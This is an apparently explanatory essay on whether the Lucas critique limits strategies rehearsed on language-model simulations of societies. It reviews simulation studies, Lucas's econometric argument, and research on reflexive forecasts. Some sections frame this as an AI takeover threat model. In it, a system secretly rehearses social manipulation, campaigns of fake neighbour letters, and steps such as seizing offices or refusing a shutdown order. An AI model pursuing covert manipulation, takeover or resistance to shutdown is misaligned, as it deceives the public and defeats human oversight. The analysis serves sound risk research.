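# Does the Lucas critique undermine strategies tested on simulated societies?

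## Testing a strategy on a simulated society, and the objection to it

A rehearsal is a test of a strategy on a simulated population before anyone uses it on the real one. The planner, who may be a government, a firm, a political campaign or an AI system, builds software agents that stand in for real people or institutions, tries a message, tax or threat on them, and observes what they do. If the result is bad, the planner changes the strategy and tries again, which takes some computing time. Economists and military staffs have worked in roughly this way for decades, using equations and war games. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now play the people.

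A simulated population's behaviour comes from records of the past, but real people may behave differently once somebody starts trying to steer them. Economists call one form of this objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that behaviour estimated under one policy may not continue under another, because people's decision rules depend on the policy.

### How a language model becomes a population

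The planner begins with a description of each person, which can be one line of demographic facts, a paragraph of self-description, a list of past survey answers or a full interview. A program puts the description into the model's prompt, adds a question or a situation, and instructs the model to respond as that person would. It repeats this for everyone in the sample and combines the answers as a pollster would, weighting them so that the sample matches the census. To estimate the effect of a message, the program shows it to some agents but not others and takes the difference between the two groups' average answers.

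The planner then compares the simulation's output with records of real behaviour. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a clear example. Pew made a "digital twin" for each of several thousand members of its survey panel, asked the twins questions that the members had already answered, and compared the two sets of results. If the simulation doesn't match the records, the planner can calibrate it, which means adjusting it until its output fits the recorded behaviour. Sometimes rewording a prompt is enough. The planner can also adjust the model itself. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and got better predictions for studies that the models had never seen.

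To be more like a society than a poll, agents have to remember things and interact with one another, not just answer questions one at a time. An early attempt, *Generative Agents* (2023), put 25 agents in a small virtual town for two simulated days. The researchers then interviewed each agent to find out whether news of a Valentine's Day party and a mayoral candidacy had spread. They also found that the density of the network of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

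Scale and cost are no longer much of an obstacle. *S²-MAS* (2026) provides 500 million personas. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that runs on a laptop and gets the direction of opinion differences between groups right about 84% of the time, slightly better than two much larger commercial models. Researchers are also increasingly using simulations to study policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists simulations of a universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents, of interventions against vaccine hesitancy, and of countries' positions on international events.

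### Two early results and what came after them

Much of the method's credibility rests on two papers from 2024. For the first, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults and had an AI interviewer talk with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers put each participant's whole transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. The participants themselves completed a set of surveys, games and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later.

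The second sitting matters because people do not always give the same answer twice. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, participants repeated their own earlier answer 81% of the time. The agents matched it 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the widely quoted result that the agents were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Agents given only demographic facts reached 71% on the same measure. The agents also reproduced the outcomes of five social science experiments, showing an effect in the same four as the participants and none in the fifth.

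Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model can predict how people respond to an intervention, which is closer to what a planner wants to know. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. A treatment was typically a short text or other stimulus, and its effect was the difference it made to participants' later answers. They had GPT-4, then a leading model, simulate the responses of a representative sample in each condition, and compared the simulated effects with the measured ones. The correlation was 0.85, as good as human forecasters or better. For studies still unpublished, which could not have been in the model's training data, the correlation was 0.90.

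A correlation of this kind is high when a model predicts effects in the right order and in the right proportion to each other, whatever their absolute size. If every prediction were five times too large, the correlation would not change. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, has a slightly different count of effects and reports that the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes. It also expands a second set of tests, on megastudies, which are large trials that test many interventions against each other, from nine megastudies with 346 effects in the working paper to 15 with 606. Correlations for the megastudies were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

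Park and colleagues have since revised their paper too, rerunning the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than the GPT-4o they used originally. The agents built from interviews now match 69.4% of survey answers, almost the same share as before, though the figures may not be strictly comparable because the revision drops 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Adding participants' other survey answers to the prompt raises the match by about three percentage points. Even with both sources, the simulation overstates the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

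The results from the economic games look worse for a planner. In these games people make small decisions with real money, such as how much to entrust to a stranger, which is closer to strategic behaviour than any attitude survey. In the revision, the agents predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone, and richer personal information did not help. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money.

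Other tests found similarly useful but patchy accuracy. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested their system on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, in which researchers observe behaviour outside a survey. It predicted the outcomes with 78% accuracy and had most trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In a replication of 154 psychology experiments by Cui and colleagues, summarised in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another. A strategy meant for particular people in a particular situation depends heavily on interactions.

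Still, a planner often needs only the ranking. Someone choosing among twenty messages wants to know which works best, and can tolerate an inflated estimate of how well it works. Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that he would now certainly simulate the experiment before testing a message on climate or vaccines, to add to his own intuition. This claim is more modest than the one Stafford quotes in *Predicting human behaviour* from the simulation company Simile, which describes a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". Three of the interview study's authors founded Simile.

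### Why rehearsal matters for AI risk

Some arguments that an AI system could take over from humanity assume that it would be far better than people at strategy and social manipulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed both among six "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Strategizing would let a system achieve distant goals against intelligent opposition, and social manipulation would let it recruit supporters and influence states. In his takeover scenario, the system prepares in secret before it acts openly.

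Anyone making such an argument has to explain where the skill comes from. In board games, it comes from practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing millions of games against itself, which worked because the practice games had exactly the same rules as real ones. Politics offers no comparable practice. Coups and elections are rare, their results take years to come in, and a system that practised on real people would risk discovery.

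Rehearsal is one proposed way around the difficulty. With a good enough simulated society, a system could run the same campaign ten thousand times with variations and learn from its failures without any real person noticing. Nobody has demonstrated this. The studies above concern surveys, messages and small games, and none of them trains a strategist on a simulated society and then tests it on a real one. The objection matters because a system would still need to practise in the world, where others can watch it and respond, unless rehearsed results carry over well enough for it to be practised before it first acts there.

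### The objection

The argument against relying on a rehearsal runs as follows:

1. The planner fits the simulation to records of how people behaved under past conditions.
2. How people behave depends in part on what they believe others are doing to them, and why.
3. Carrying out the strategy changes those beliefs.
4. So the behaviour that the strategy meets may differ from the behaviour in the simulation, and the rehearsed result need not carry over.

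No single author seems to have made this argument about AI strategy in full. Its parts come from macroeconomics, the philosophy of social science and game theory. Stafford comes close when he sets out the researcher Dokyun Lee's case against simulated survey respondents: a model that captures observed behaviour but not its causes has no basis for extrapolating to new situations, and new situations keep arising because people adapt. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), who favour such simulations, also list generalization to unfamiliar contexts in *Position* as one of the five challenges the field has to meet. The objection to rehearsal is narrower than either of these, because it concerns new situations that the planner's own strategy creates.

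The premises are not equally secure. Language models satisfy the first in two ways, since they learn from text that people have already written and the planner then calibrates them against existing data. But that text includes many accounts of people who discovered that someone was deceiving them, so "past conditions" may cover more than it appears to. The second premise is hard to deny in general, but it doesn't specify how large the dependence is. The third is false for some strategies. A covert strategy that nobody ever notices doesn't change beliefs about the planner, and one more advertisement of a familiar kind barely changes them.

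The objection also shows only that the result *need not* carry over, so it may often do so. Nor does it establish the direction of any error, since people who notice a strategy may go along with it more readily than their simulated counterparts did. The objection matters most when the planner uses the simulation to predict what will happen. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, contrasts treating a policy simulation as a crystal ball in this way with using it to explore, by varying the assumptions to find the conditions under which a strategy succeeds or fails.

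Premise 3 can come true in at least three ways, and conflating them causes much confusion. Suppose a planner wants a referendum to pass and simulates a campaign of personal messages that appear to come from neighbours. In the simulation, 54% vote in favour.

People may re-optimise, meaning that they keep pursuing their own aims but find that a different rule now serves them better. The Lucas critique is about this kind of change. For example, it makes sense for voters to trust a note from a neighbour while such notes are rare and honest, but to ignore them once every household receives ten a week. Voters can make this change without knowing about the planner or wanting the campaign to fail.

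The forecast, or an action based on it, may change the outcome. If the 54% leaks to the press, some supporters will think the matter settled and stay at home, and some waverers may join what looks like the winning side. The planner can also affect the outcome without publishing anything. If the campaign cancels its last rallies because the simulation shows a safe lead, everyone can see the cancellation, and the campaign could lose its lead. Philosophers and social scientists use the term reflexivity for cases where outcomes depend on what people believe about them.

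Opponents may also try to make the plan fail, which is called adversarial adaptation. For example, the rival campaign could see the messages, work out which voters they target and buy advertisements that expose the neighbours as fictitious. A voter who has stopped reading the notes hurts the plan by accident and at no particular point, whereas the rival campaign looks for its weakest point. An average over likely reactions will therefore tend to understate the harm.

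These cases all differ from a simulation that was wrong from the start. If only 46% of the real country would have voted yes on the day of the rehearsal, before any message went out, then the planner has a bad model and nobody has reacted to anything. Such errors are common. Two Pew Research Center reports from 2026 found them among respondents on whom no one had tried a strategy. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* reports that the digital twins missed the answers of real Americans by 12 percentage points on average over nearly 300 questions. *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* reports that 98% of the twins said China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, against 42% of the public.

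The two kinds of failure need different checks. A planner can detect plain inaccuracy in advance by comparing the simulation with a fresh survey, and can reduce it with better data. But the survey would show very little about how people would respond to a campaign that has not begun. A small trial on real people would catch some of the re-optimising, but a trial small enough to go unnoticed would not show how the press and the other side would react.

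## The Lucas critique and how far it holds in practice

Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the Kentucky depository where the United States keeps much of its gold, because the guards keep robbers away. An analyst with only the records would find no robberies in any year, however much the government had spent on guards, and might wrongly conclude that the guards make no difference and could be removed. Her records are accurate, but they only describe how robbers behave while the guards are there.

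Economists use this story to explain the Lucas critique, which is related to two better-known maxims. Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, and Campbell's law is that people corrupt a social indicator once decisions depend on it. Lucas found most of his idea implicit in earlier work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, and did not claim it was new. His contribution was to apply it to how governments then chose policies, which was by testing them on a model fitted to past data.

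### What Lucas argued

The models of the early 1970s were large systems of equations for spending, investment, wages and prices. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote their common form as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is whatever the government controls, such as tax rates, and ε is random shocks. θ is a list of numbers describing how people respond, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. Economists estimate θ from past data. To compare two policies, they feed two sequences of x into the equations and see what happens to y. A rehearsal has the same structure, in that the planner varies the strategy and holds the people fixed.

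The comparison is only valid if θ stays the same whichever policy the government chooses, and Lucas denied that it would. The numbers in θ summarise decisions that people made with some view of the future. What a household spends out of a tax rebate depends on whether it expects another one next year, and that depends on how the government usually behaves. So Lucas stopped treating policy as an arbitrary sequence of x and described it as a rule:

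x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

The term λ describes how the government reacts to events, such as how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up by one point, and η stands for random departures from the rule. The rest of the economy then follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The only difference from the first equation is that θ now depends on λ. A change of policy is a change in λ, which alters both what the government does and how people respond to it. A simulation with a fixed θ includes only the first effect.

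Lucas was explicit that his concern was the gap between the true θ before the policy change and the true θ after it, not the gap between the estimated θ and the true one. Better measurement would not help, because an economist who knew the true θ before the change perfectly would still get the forecast wrong.

The models did forecast well a few quarters ahead, and under the standard theory this was evidence that their long-run policy simulations were also reliable. Lucas disagreed. As long as the government keeps to one rule, the parameters θ(λ) stay constant, so a model with roughly the right values will forecast well. Those forecasts aren't evidence of what the values would be under another rule.

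The forecasters also did not treat θ as constant in practice. They made little use of data from before 1947, although more data should have sharpened their estimates if θ were constant. They re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation had been running too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average size of the recent misses. Lucas compared this practice with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ drifts at random from one period to the next. In that model, frequent correction keeps next quarter's forecast close to the truth, but the uncertainty of a long-run simulation is unlimited. For the same reason, a simulated electorate recalibrated against new polls every month could track opinion very well, but that record would be no evidence of how the electorate would respond to a strategy it had not yet encountered.

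### Two worked examples

In 1967 the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much tax policy affects firms' spending on equipment. One of the policies they studied was an investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of a new machine from its tax bill. Their method treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments often use such a credit to bring investment forward during a slump, which works only if firms expect the credit to end.

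This example uses a $100 machine, a 10% credit, and Lucas's values for the cost of capital (r = 0.14) and the depreciation rate (δ = 0.15). The yearly cost of having the machine is what the firm pays for it, plus a year's return on that money, minus what the machine is worth a year later. A year-old machine is worth 85% of the price of a new one after any credit then in force. With no credit now or expected, the yearly cost is 114 − 85 = $29. With a permanent credit, the firm pays only $90, but its old machine is also worth less because buyers can get new ones for $90. The yearly cost is then 102.6 − 76.5 = $26.10, which is $2.90 less than without the credit.

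If the credit will be gone next year, the firm buys at $90 and then owns a machine that it can value against a full price of $100. Its cost falls to 102.6 − 85 = $17.60. There is a further effect in the years without a credit. A firm that buys in such a year runs the risk that a credit will arrive and cheapen its machine, which is a reason to wait. The comparison between years with and without the credit depends on both effects:

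| What firms believe about the credit | Yearly cost without it | Yearly cost with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never expected, then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Lasts one year, returns after five years on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so the differences can be compared directly. The alternating credit has about 7 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method would give. In the second row, which Lucas considered more realistic, the ratio is about 4.5. He presented these ratios as orders of magnitude. He had assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that a better treatment of delays would probably lower the ratio, though the true effect might still be several times the published estimate.

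The firms are identical in every row, with the same machines, cost of capital and customers. Economists call these policy-invariant, structural or "deep" parameters. Lucas could calculate the new response because he started from them and let beliefs vary. The old method underestimated the policy's effect, and a planner whose simulated people respond weakly could be making the same mistake.

The second example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be lower, and output higher, when inflation is high. Many economists in the 1960s took it to mean that a government could raise employment by accepting more inflation. Lucas built a small model in which the curve appears in the data but the government cannot use it in this way.

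Each seller in the model sees the price of its own product and has to guess why it has risen. If all prices are rising, there is no reason to produce more. If only the seller's own price is rising relative to others, there is. The seller knows from experience how much the general price level moves unexpectedly, with variance σ², and how much individual prices move around it, with variance τ². The best guess is that a share

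w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any surprise in its price is a real change in relative price. Output therefore rises above normal by β·w times the unexpected part of inflation, where β measures how readily sellers shift production over time.

An economist studying this economy would see higher output whenever inflation was unexpectedly high and estimate a slope of β·w. If τ² and σ² are both 1, w is one half. Suppose the government then tries to exploit the relationship by stimulating demand erratically, which raises σ² to 9. Sellers learn that most price rises are general ones, w drops to one tenth, and the slope falls to a fifth of what it was. If the government instead raises inflation steadily, sellers come to expect it and it has no effect on output. β stays the same in both cases, but the curve depended on sellers being surprised, and the policy changed what they expected.

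### What Lucas said about deception

Both calculations assume that people know the new rule. The firms know how often the credit comes and goes, and the sellers know how variable prices are. Lucas needed this assumption to work out θ(λ). If people know λ, an economist who also knows it can calculate their best response. Otherwise, their response depends on what they believe instead, which the model does not specify.

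Lucas applied his critique to deception while discussing household spending. The economist Franklin Fisher had remarked that policymakers may still fool people some of the time, even if they cannot fool all of them all of the time. Lucas accepted this but denied that it helped the forecaster. If a policy involved deliberate "fooling" of consumers, he wrote, it would not be clear how to apply even the correct theory of consumption, so the response would be impossible to forecast. There was also no reason to expect the old equations to do better.

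Lucas took nearly the same view of policies that the government does not announce. If a policy changes through a series of decisions with no stated pattern, people discover the change gradually, and at first perhaps only as more noise. Their behaviour may then shift, but in an unsystematic way that an econometrician cannot predict. He thought this limit applied to "conceivable future models" as well as to those of his own day. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond have to take them "into their confidence".

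Lucas argued that the results of deception cannot be forecast, though a deceptive plan may still succeed. This is a problem for a planner who rehearses a hidden strategy on a simulated society, because the rehearsal is meant to predict the results. If the strategy is open, the planner can reason from shared knowledge about how people will respond, though they also have a chance to resist. Secrecy reduces resistance, but it also gives the planner less basis for predicting any resistance that does occur.

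How much the Lucas critique matters depends on how much voters know about the strategy. In the campaign of false letters from neighbours, the simulation is most trustworthy while nobody suspects anything. Then some voters notice that they are getting a lot of letters. A few blame the other party, a few suspect a foreign government, and most think little of it. What happens next depends on which explanation spreads. Lucas's warning applies fully at this stage, because voters share no belief from which the planner could calculate their response. If a newspaper then exposes the operation, voters share a view again, but the planner may have very little data about it. The simulated figure of 54% applies only to the first stage, and the planner does not control how long that stage lasts.

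A covert planner has more reason than a finance ministry to hope to finish before people adapt, at least until the strategy is exposed, which may happen suddenly. Lucas called the hope that θ moves slowly "both false and misleading". Some policies change behaviour at once. His example was an explicitly temporary surcharge on income tax. Households know that the surcharge will end because the government has said so, and from the first month they cut their spending by less than the old equations predict. A secret strategy is not announced, and Lucas himself expected adaptation to be slow in most cases.

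The claim about all conceivable models deserves less weight than the rest. It follows if the only way to pin down people's beliefs is to assume they are correct, but a good account of how people come to suspect something, and what they then do, would be another way. Economists in 1976 had no such account that they could put into a forecasting model. Supporters of language-model agents hope these can fill the gap, because such agents can reason about unfamiliar situations.

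### Tests on real economies

Lucas showed that θ can depend on policy, but how much it does has to be measured from data. Lucas agreed. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, quotes him and Thomas Sargent as writing that whether a model is structural is "an empirical, not theoretical" question. The usual test is to estimate the equations for the behaviour of everyone except the policymaker before and after a known change in policy, then check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

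In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also tested the critique on the demand for money in the United Kingdom and counted the result, along with numerous other studies, as a refutation. The lack of support is partly due to a lack of testing, because for two decades economists had mostly cited the paper for its logic and few had tried to measure the effect.

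Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argued that large failures of economic forecasts are not sufficient evidence for the Lucas critique. He broke the error of a standard forecasting model into its possible sources and asked which of them repeatedly push forecasts wrong in the same direction. Apart from bad data, the main source is a shift in the average level around which the economy fluctuates. Lucas was writing about changes in how strongly people react to things. These changes multiply deviations from the average, which are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the resulting errors tend to cancel. Large forecast failures therefore mostly have causes unrelated to the critique. Hendry added that sensible people in an economy prone to sudden shifts would forecast by robust rules of thumb, which they need not revise whenever policy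 changes.

However, one of his simulations shows that a change can matter a great deal to a planner and still go undetected. He built an artificial economy of two variables, ran it for 120 periods, and halfway through changed three of the four coefficients that link each period to the last, switching the sign of all three. The standard test detected the break less than 25% of the time, even when the economist knew exactly when to look. Yet most of the economy's responses to a shock had reversed direction, so a policy adviser using the estimated model would have given misleading advice.

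If decision rules depend on expectations, the natural remedy is to build models from deep parameters, with people who look ahead. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested this remedy by comparing a backward-looking model, in which inflation and output depend only on their own past and on past interest rates, with forward-looking models derived from households and firms that optimise. They used quarterly American data from 1966 to 1997, a period in which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed its conduct several times, most clearly in October 1979, when it altered its operating procedures under its new chairman, Paul Volcker.

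The backward-looking model is the kind Lucas criticized, yet it held up better than the forward-looking models. It showed no sign of instability across the 1979 break, with test p-values between 0.35 and 0.66 depending on how much later data was included. For the simplest forward-looking model, the p-values were below one in ten million. A version that allowed for persistent shocks did better but was still unstable at the 5% level. When the models were estimated on data up to 1979 and then run forward, the backward-looking model's inflation predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation, compared with −0.90 for the simplest forward-looking model.

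Deep parameters may still exist despite this result. The forward-looking models fitted the data badly to begin with, and the instability of the simplest one came entirely from shifts in its intercepts. Estrella and Fuhrer tested a particular set of guesses about people's goals and expectations, and if such guesses are wrong, the estimated parameters will shift when policy does. When they estimated the most likely date of a break from the data instead of taking it from the history of the Federal Reserve, the test rejected the stability of the backward-looking model too, with a p-value of about 0.02. They advised testing every model for stability before using it for policy, whatever its theoretical basis. That advice applies as much to a planner whose simulated agents follow a theory of human motivation as to one whose agents merely copy past behaviour.

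Rudebusch examined why the backward-looking equations might have looked so stable even if people do take policy into account. He simulated an economy in which the Lucas critique is true by construction: people look ahead, know the central bank's rule, and recognise a change in it as soon as it happens. For 120 quarters the bank follows a rule like the one economists have estimated for the 1960s and 1970s, and for the next 120 it follows the tougher one estimated for the 1980s and 1990s. In one pair of estimates, the interest rate rises by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in the early period and by 1.53 points in the later one. Rudebusch scaled such figures up somewhat to keep the simulated economy from becoming unstable. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the data, as an economist who didn't know how the economy worked might, and tested it for a break at the date the rule changed.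 He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of rules and models.

A test of this kind wrongly detects a break 5% of the time when nothing has changed. When policy did change, it typically detected a break about 6% of the time, and never in more than 15.8% of samples. The estimated coefficients hardly differed between the two halves, so the test's low power was not the only explanation. The policy changes were large by central banking standards, but the economy was not very sensitive to interest rates, so they had little effect on the equations for everybody else. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that sensitivity, the detection rate rose to 45% in one case.

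Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, objected that the usual tests assume the random shocks to the estimated equations are equally large before and after the policy change. In a model where people look ahead, the policy change itself alters the size of those shocks, and a test that ignores this easily misses a break in the equations. In their simulations, the standard test detected a real change in the inflation equation 9% of the time, and a corrected test 45% of the time. With about twice as much data, the figures were 19% and 78%. On American data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in the equations for output or inflation, while the corrected test found one in each. Further tests dated these breaks to 1983 and 1981, soon after a break in the interest-rate rule in 1980.

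This result considerably weakens the earlier negative findings, but it has two limitations. First, the simulations give strong results largely because they assume that policy in the 1970s was too weak to anchor the economy, so that inflation could follow many different paths. When Lubik and Surico assumed a milder change, between two rules that both keep the economy anchored, the corrected test detected it in the inflation equation only 23% of the time. Second, the main reason to attribute the breaks in the real data to policy is their timing, and other things also changed around 1980.

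The effect Lucas described seems to be real but modest for the policy changes that economists have been able to study. In those changes, a central bank acting within its usual powers reacted somewhat more strongly to inflation, so they don't show that the effect would also be modest in an attempt to manipulate a society. Rudebusch warned that a model that held up under past policy shifts may be unsuitable for policies "outside the historical experience". The tests give more support to strategies that are close to what people already encounter every week.

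### Two ways to forecast despite the critique

Economists have since worked out conditions under which one can use a model fitted to the past and still respect Lucas's argument. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed one in 2003. They assumed that people are never certain what a government will do and expect it to depart from its usual rule now and then. A small departure therefore gives nobody a reason to think that the rule has changed. They called such a departure a modest intervention.

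"Modest Policy Interventions", by Leeper and Zha, divides a policy's impact into its direct effects, which occur while people's beliefs about the rule stay the same, and the effects of a change in those beliefs. A model estimated while a single rule was in force captures the direct effects. The adviser should therefore report both the model's projection and how likely the policy is to make people revise their beliefs. If that is unlikely, the projection is a good approximation. It is ordinary for a central bank to set its interest rate a quarter of a point above what everyone expected. If it does so at eight meetings in a row, people will start to wonder whether it has a new target, even though each step was as small as the first.

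Harrison, an economist at the Bank of England, applied the same standard to announcements about future interest rates. The models that central banks normally use for this purpose assume a single policy rule, so they leave out any change in people's beliefs about it. He argued that their estimates are reliable only when an announcement is unlikely to change those beliefs. Even a true announcement can make the estimates fail if it is surprising enough.

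McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, went further and showed how to forecast the effects of a new rule, including one that people fully understand. The method works for a broad family of models in which policy affects people's decisions only through the path they expect it to take. In such a model, a household deciding whether to take out a mortgage considers the interest rates it expects over the coming years. It makes the same decision whether those rates result from an old rule plus some surprises or from a new rule.

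The economist can therefore predict the effect of a new rule without seeing it in action, provided she has observed how people respond to surprises under the old one, both immediate changes and news of future changes. Suppose she has measured the effects of an unexpected one-point rise in interest rates now and of news that rates will be one point higher next year. If the new rule would, in some situation, raise rates by half a point now and a quarter of a point next year, she adds half of the first effect to a quarter of the second. (In practice each surprise sets off a whole path of interest rates, so she has to choose the mixture that makes the combined path obey the new rule in every period.) The people whose responses she measured were already looking ahead, so the data reflect their expectations. McKay and Wolf showed that, under their assumptions, forecasts built this way are robust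 to the Lucas critique and don't require estimating any deep parameters.

The method relies on strong assumptions. Responses must be proportional, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect and a cut has the opposite effect of an equal rise. Policy must affect people only through the path they expect it to take. In its full form, the method also needs evidence on the effects of news about every future date that the new rule affects, but real data usually provide only a few usable surprises. McKay and Wolf discuss what can be done with limited evidence.

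### Could an attack on a society meet these conditions?

The early stages of a covert attack may well be modest in Leeper and Zha's sense. Societies are used to advertising, lobbying, leaks and some lying. A few hundred misleading letters in a large electorate, or some extra donations to a friendly think tank, are within that normal range, and people will react to them much as they reacted to similar things before. A rehearsal may therefore forecast this stage reasonably well.

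But modesty depends on the whole sequence of steps. A planner who takes many ordinary-looking steps in the same direction is in the position of the central bank with eight small surprises, except that the belief at risk is more important. People who notice the bank's pattern conclude that it has become stricter about inflation, while those who notice the planner's may conclude that somebody is trying to take control of their institutions. An attack meant to overpower a society also has to include something extraordinary sooner or later, such as seizing an office, disabling a network or refusing an order to shut down. People's responses to such acts can't be predicted from a history of small departures from normal conduct. The planner could try to keep every step below the threshold, including the last one, but this would limit the attack to what a society lets happen anyway.

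McKay and Wolf's method looks more promising at first because it is designed for large changes that people understand. A planner could try to estimate the effects of an attack by combining the measured effects of past price rises, blackouts, scandals and rumours. This requires effects to be proportional to their causes, which is the first assumption to fail. Ten times as many false letters may have ten times the effect, or they may lead to a police investigation, after which each further letter harms the sender's cause. Adding up small responses measured before exposure will not give the response after it.

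The assumption that only the expected path matters fails for a deeper reason. It requires people to behave the same way under any two policies that lead to the same path, whoever chose the policies and why. That is reasonable when a household is deciding how to respond to a change in its mortgage rate, but people who face an attack care about who is behind it. People who lose electricity for a week after a storm put up with it and wait for repairs. If they know that somebody caused the same outage to extract a concession, they may refuse the concession and look for the culprit. The planner could have excellent data on a hundred storms and still not know how many people would respond to a deliberate outage in this way.

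## Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can respond to forecasts as well as to what a government or planner does. If depositors hear that their bank will fail by Friday, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may well fail even if it was sound before. This reflexivity raises a doubt that goes beyond Lucas's argument. If a forecast helps cause an outcome, perhaps no forecast of that outcome can be right.

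### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that invalidated it. Announcing an eclipse, by contrast, has no effect on the moon. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that many of his contemporaries hoped to chart the course of the economy with the new statistical methods of the 1920s. Morgenstern thought this was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone.

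A forecast can also make itself true. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with a fictional bank run. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. In each case, a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true, and they then tend to think they were right all along.

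*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital systems that show how misleading the results can be. One predicts which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. Staff give these patients extra care, so fewer of them return and the predictions look wrong. The other predicts which patients are likely to die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because of this prediction, which then looks right because the patient dies.

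A planner who judges a simulation by the results of acting on it faces the same difficulty. Suppose the simulation wrongly predicts that one minister is more likely than the others to give way under pressure. The planner puts all its pressure on that minister, who gives way, and the planner then trusts the simulation more than it should.

It is often hard to predict which way people will react to a forecast. Election polls can move voters towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or towards the trailing one (the underdog effect). In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness, and note that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

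### Why an accurate public forecast can exist

Two papers from 1954 responded to Morgenstern and examined mathematically whether a public prediction could change events and still come true. Herbert Simon's paper studied election forecasts. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can.

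Let ŷ be the forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1, such as a share of the vote. The outcome depends on the forecast through some response function R:

y = R(ŷ)

The forecast is correct if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes ŷ a "fixed point" of R. There must be at least one fixed point if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The gap between outcome and forecast, R(ŷ) − ŷ, is zero or positive when the forecast is 0, because the outcome can't be lower, and zero or negative when the forecast is 1, because the outcome can't be higher. Since the gap can't change sign without passing through zero, the outcome must equal the forecast somewhere in that range. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends the argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

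For example, suppose a party publishes a forecast of turnout among its own supporters, who are more inclined to stay at home if they expect the others to vote. Turnout is then

R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ

A forecast of 80% produces a turnout of 40%, and a forecast of 40% produces a turnout of 60%. A forecast is accurate if it equals the turnout it produces, so ŷ = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ, which gives ŷ = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If the party announces 53.3%, then 53.3% of its supporters vote, so the forecast is accurate even though it affects turnout.

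Continuity matters because a society that reacts abruptly to forecasts may have no fixed point. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is less. A forecast of 0 or 1 then misses by 1, and even a forecast of one half misses by one half. Real institutions often have thresholds like this. School counsellors may give extra attention to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain figure, and a government may declare an emergency once the forecast is bad enough. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also found that even otherwise well-behaved economies can lack a statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

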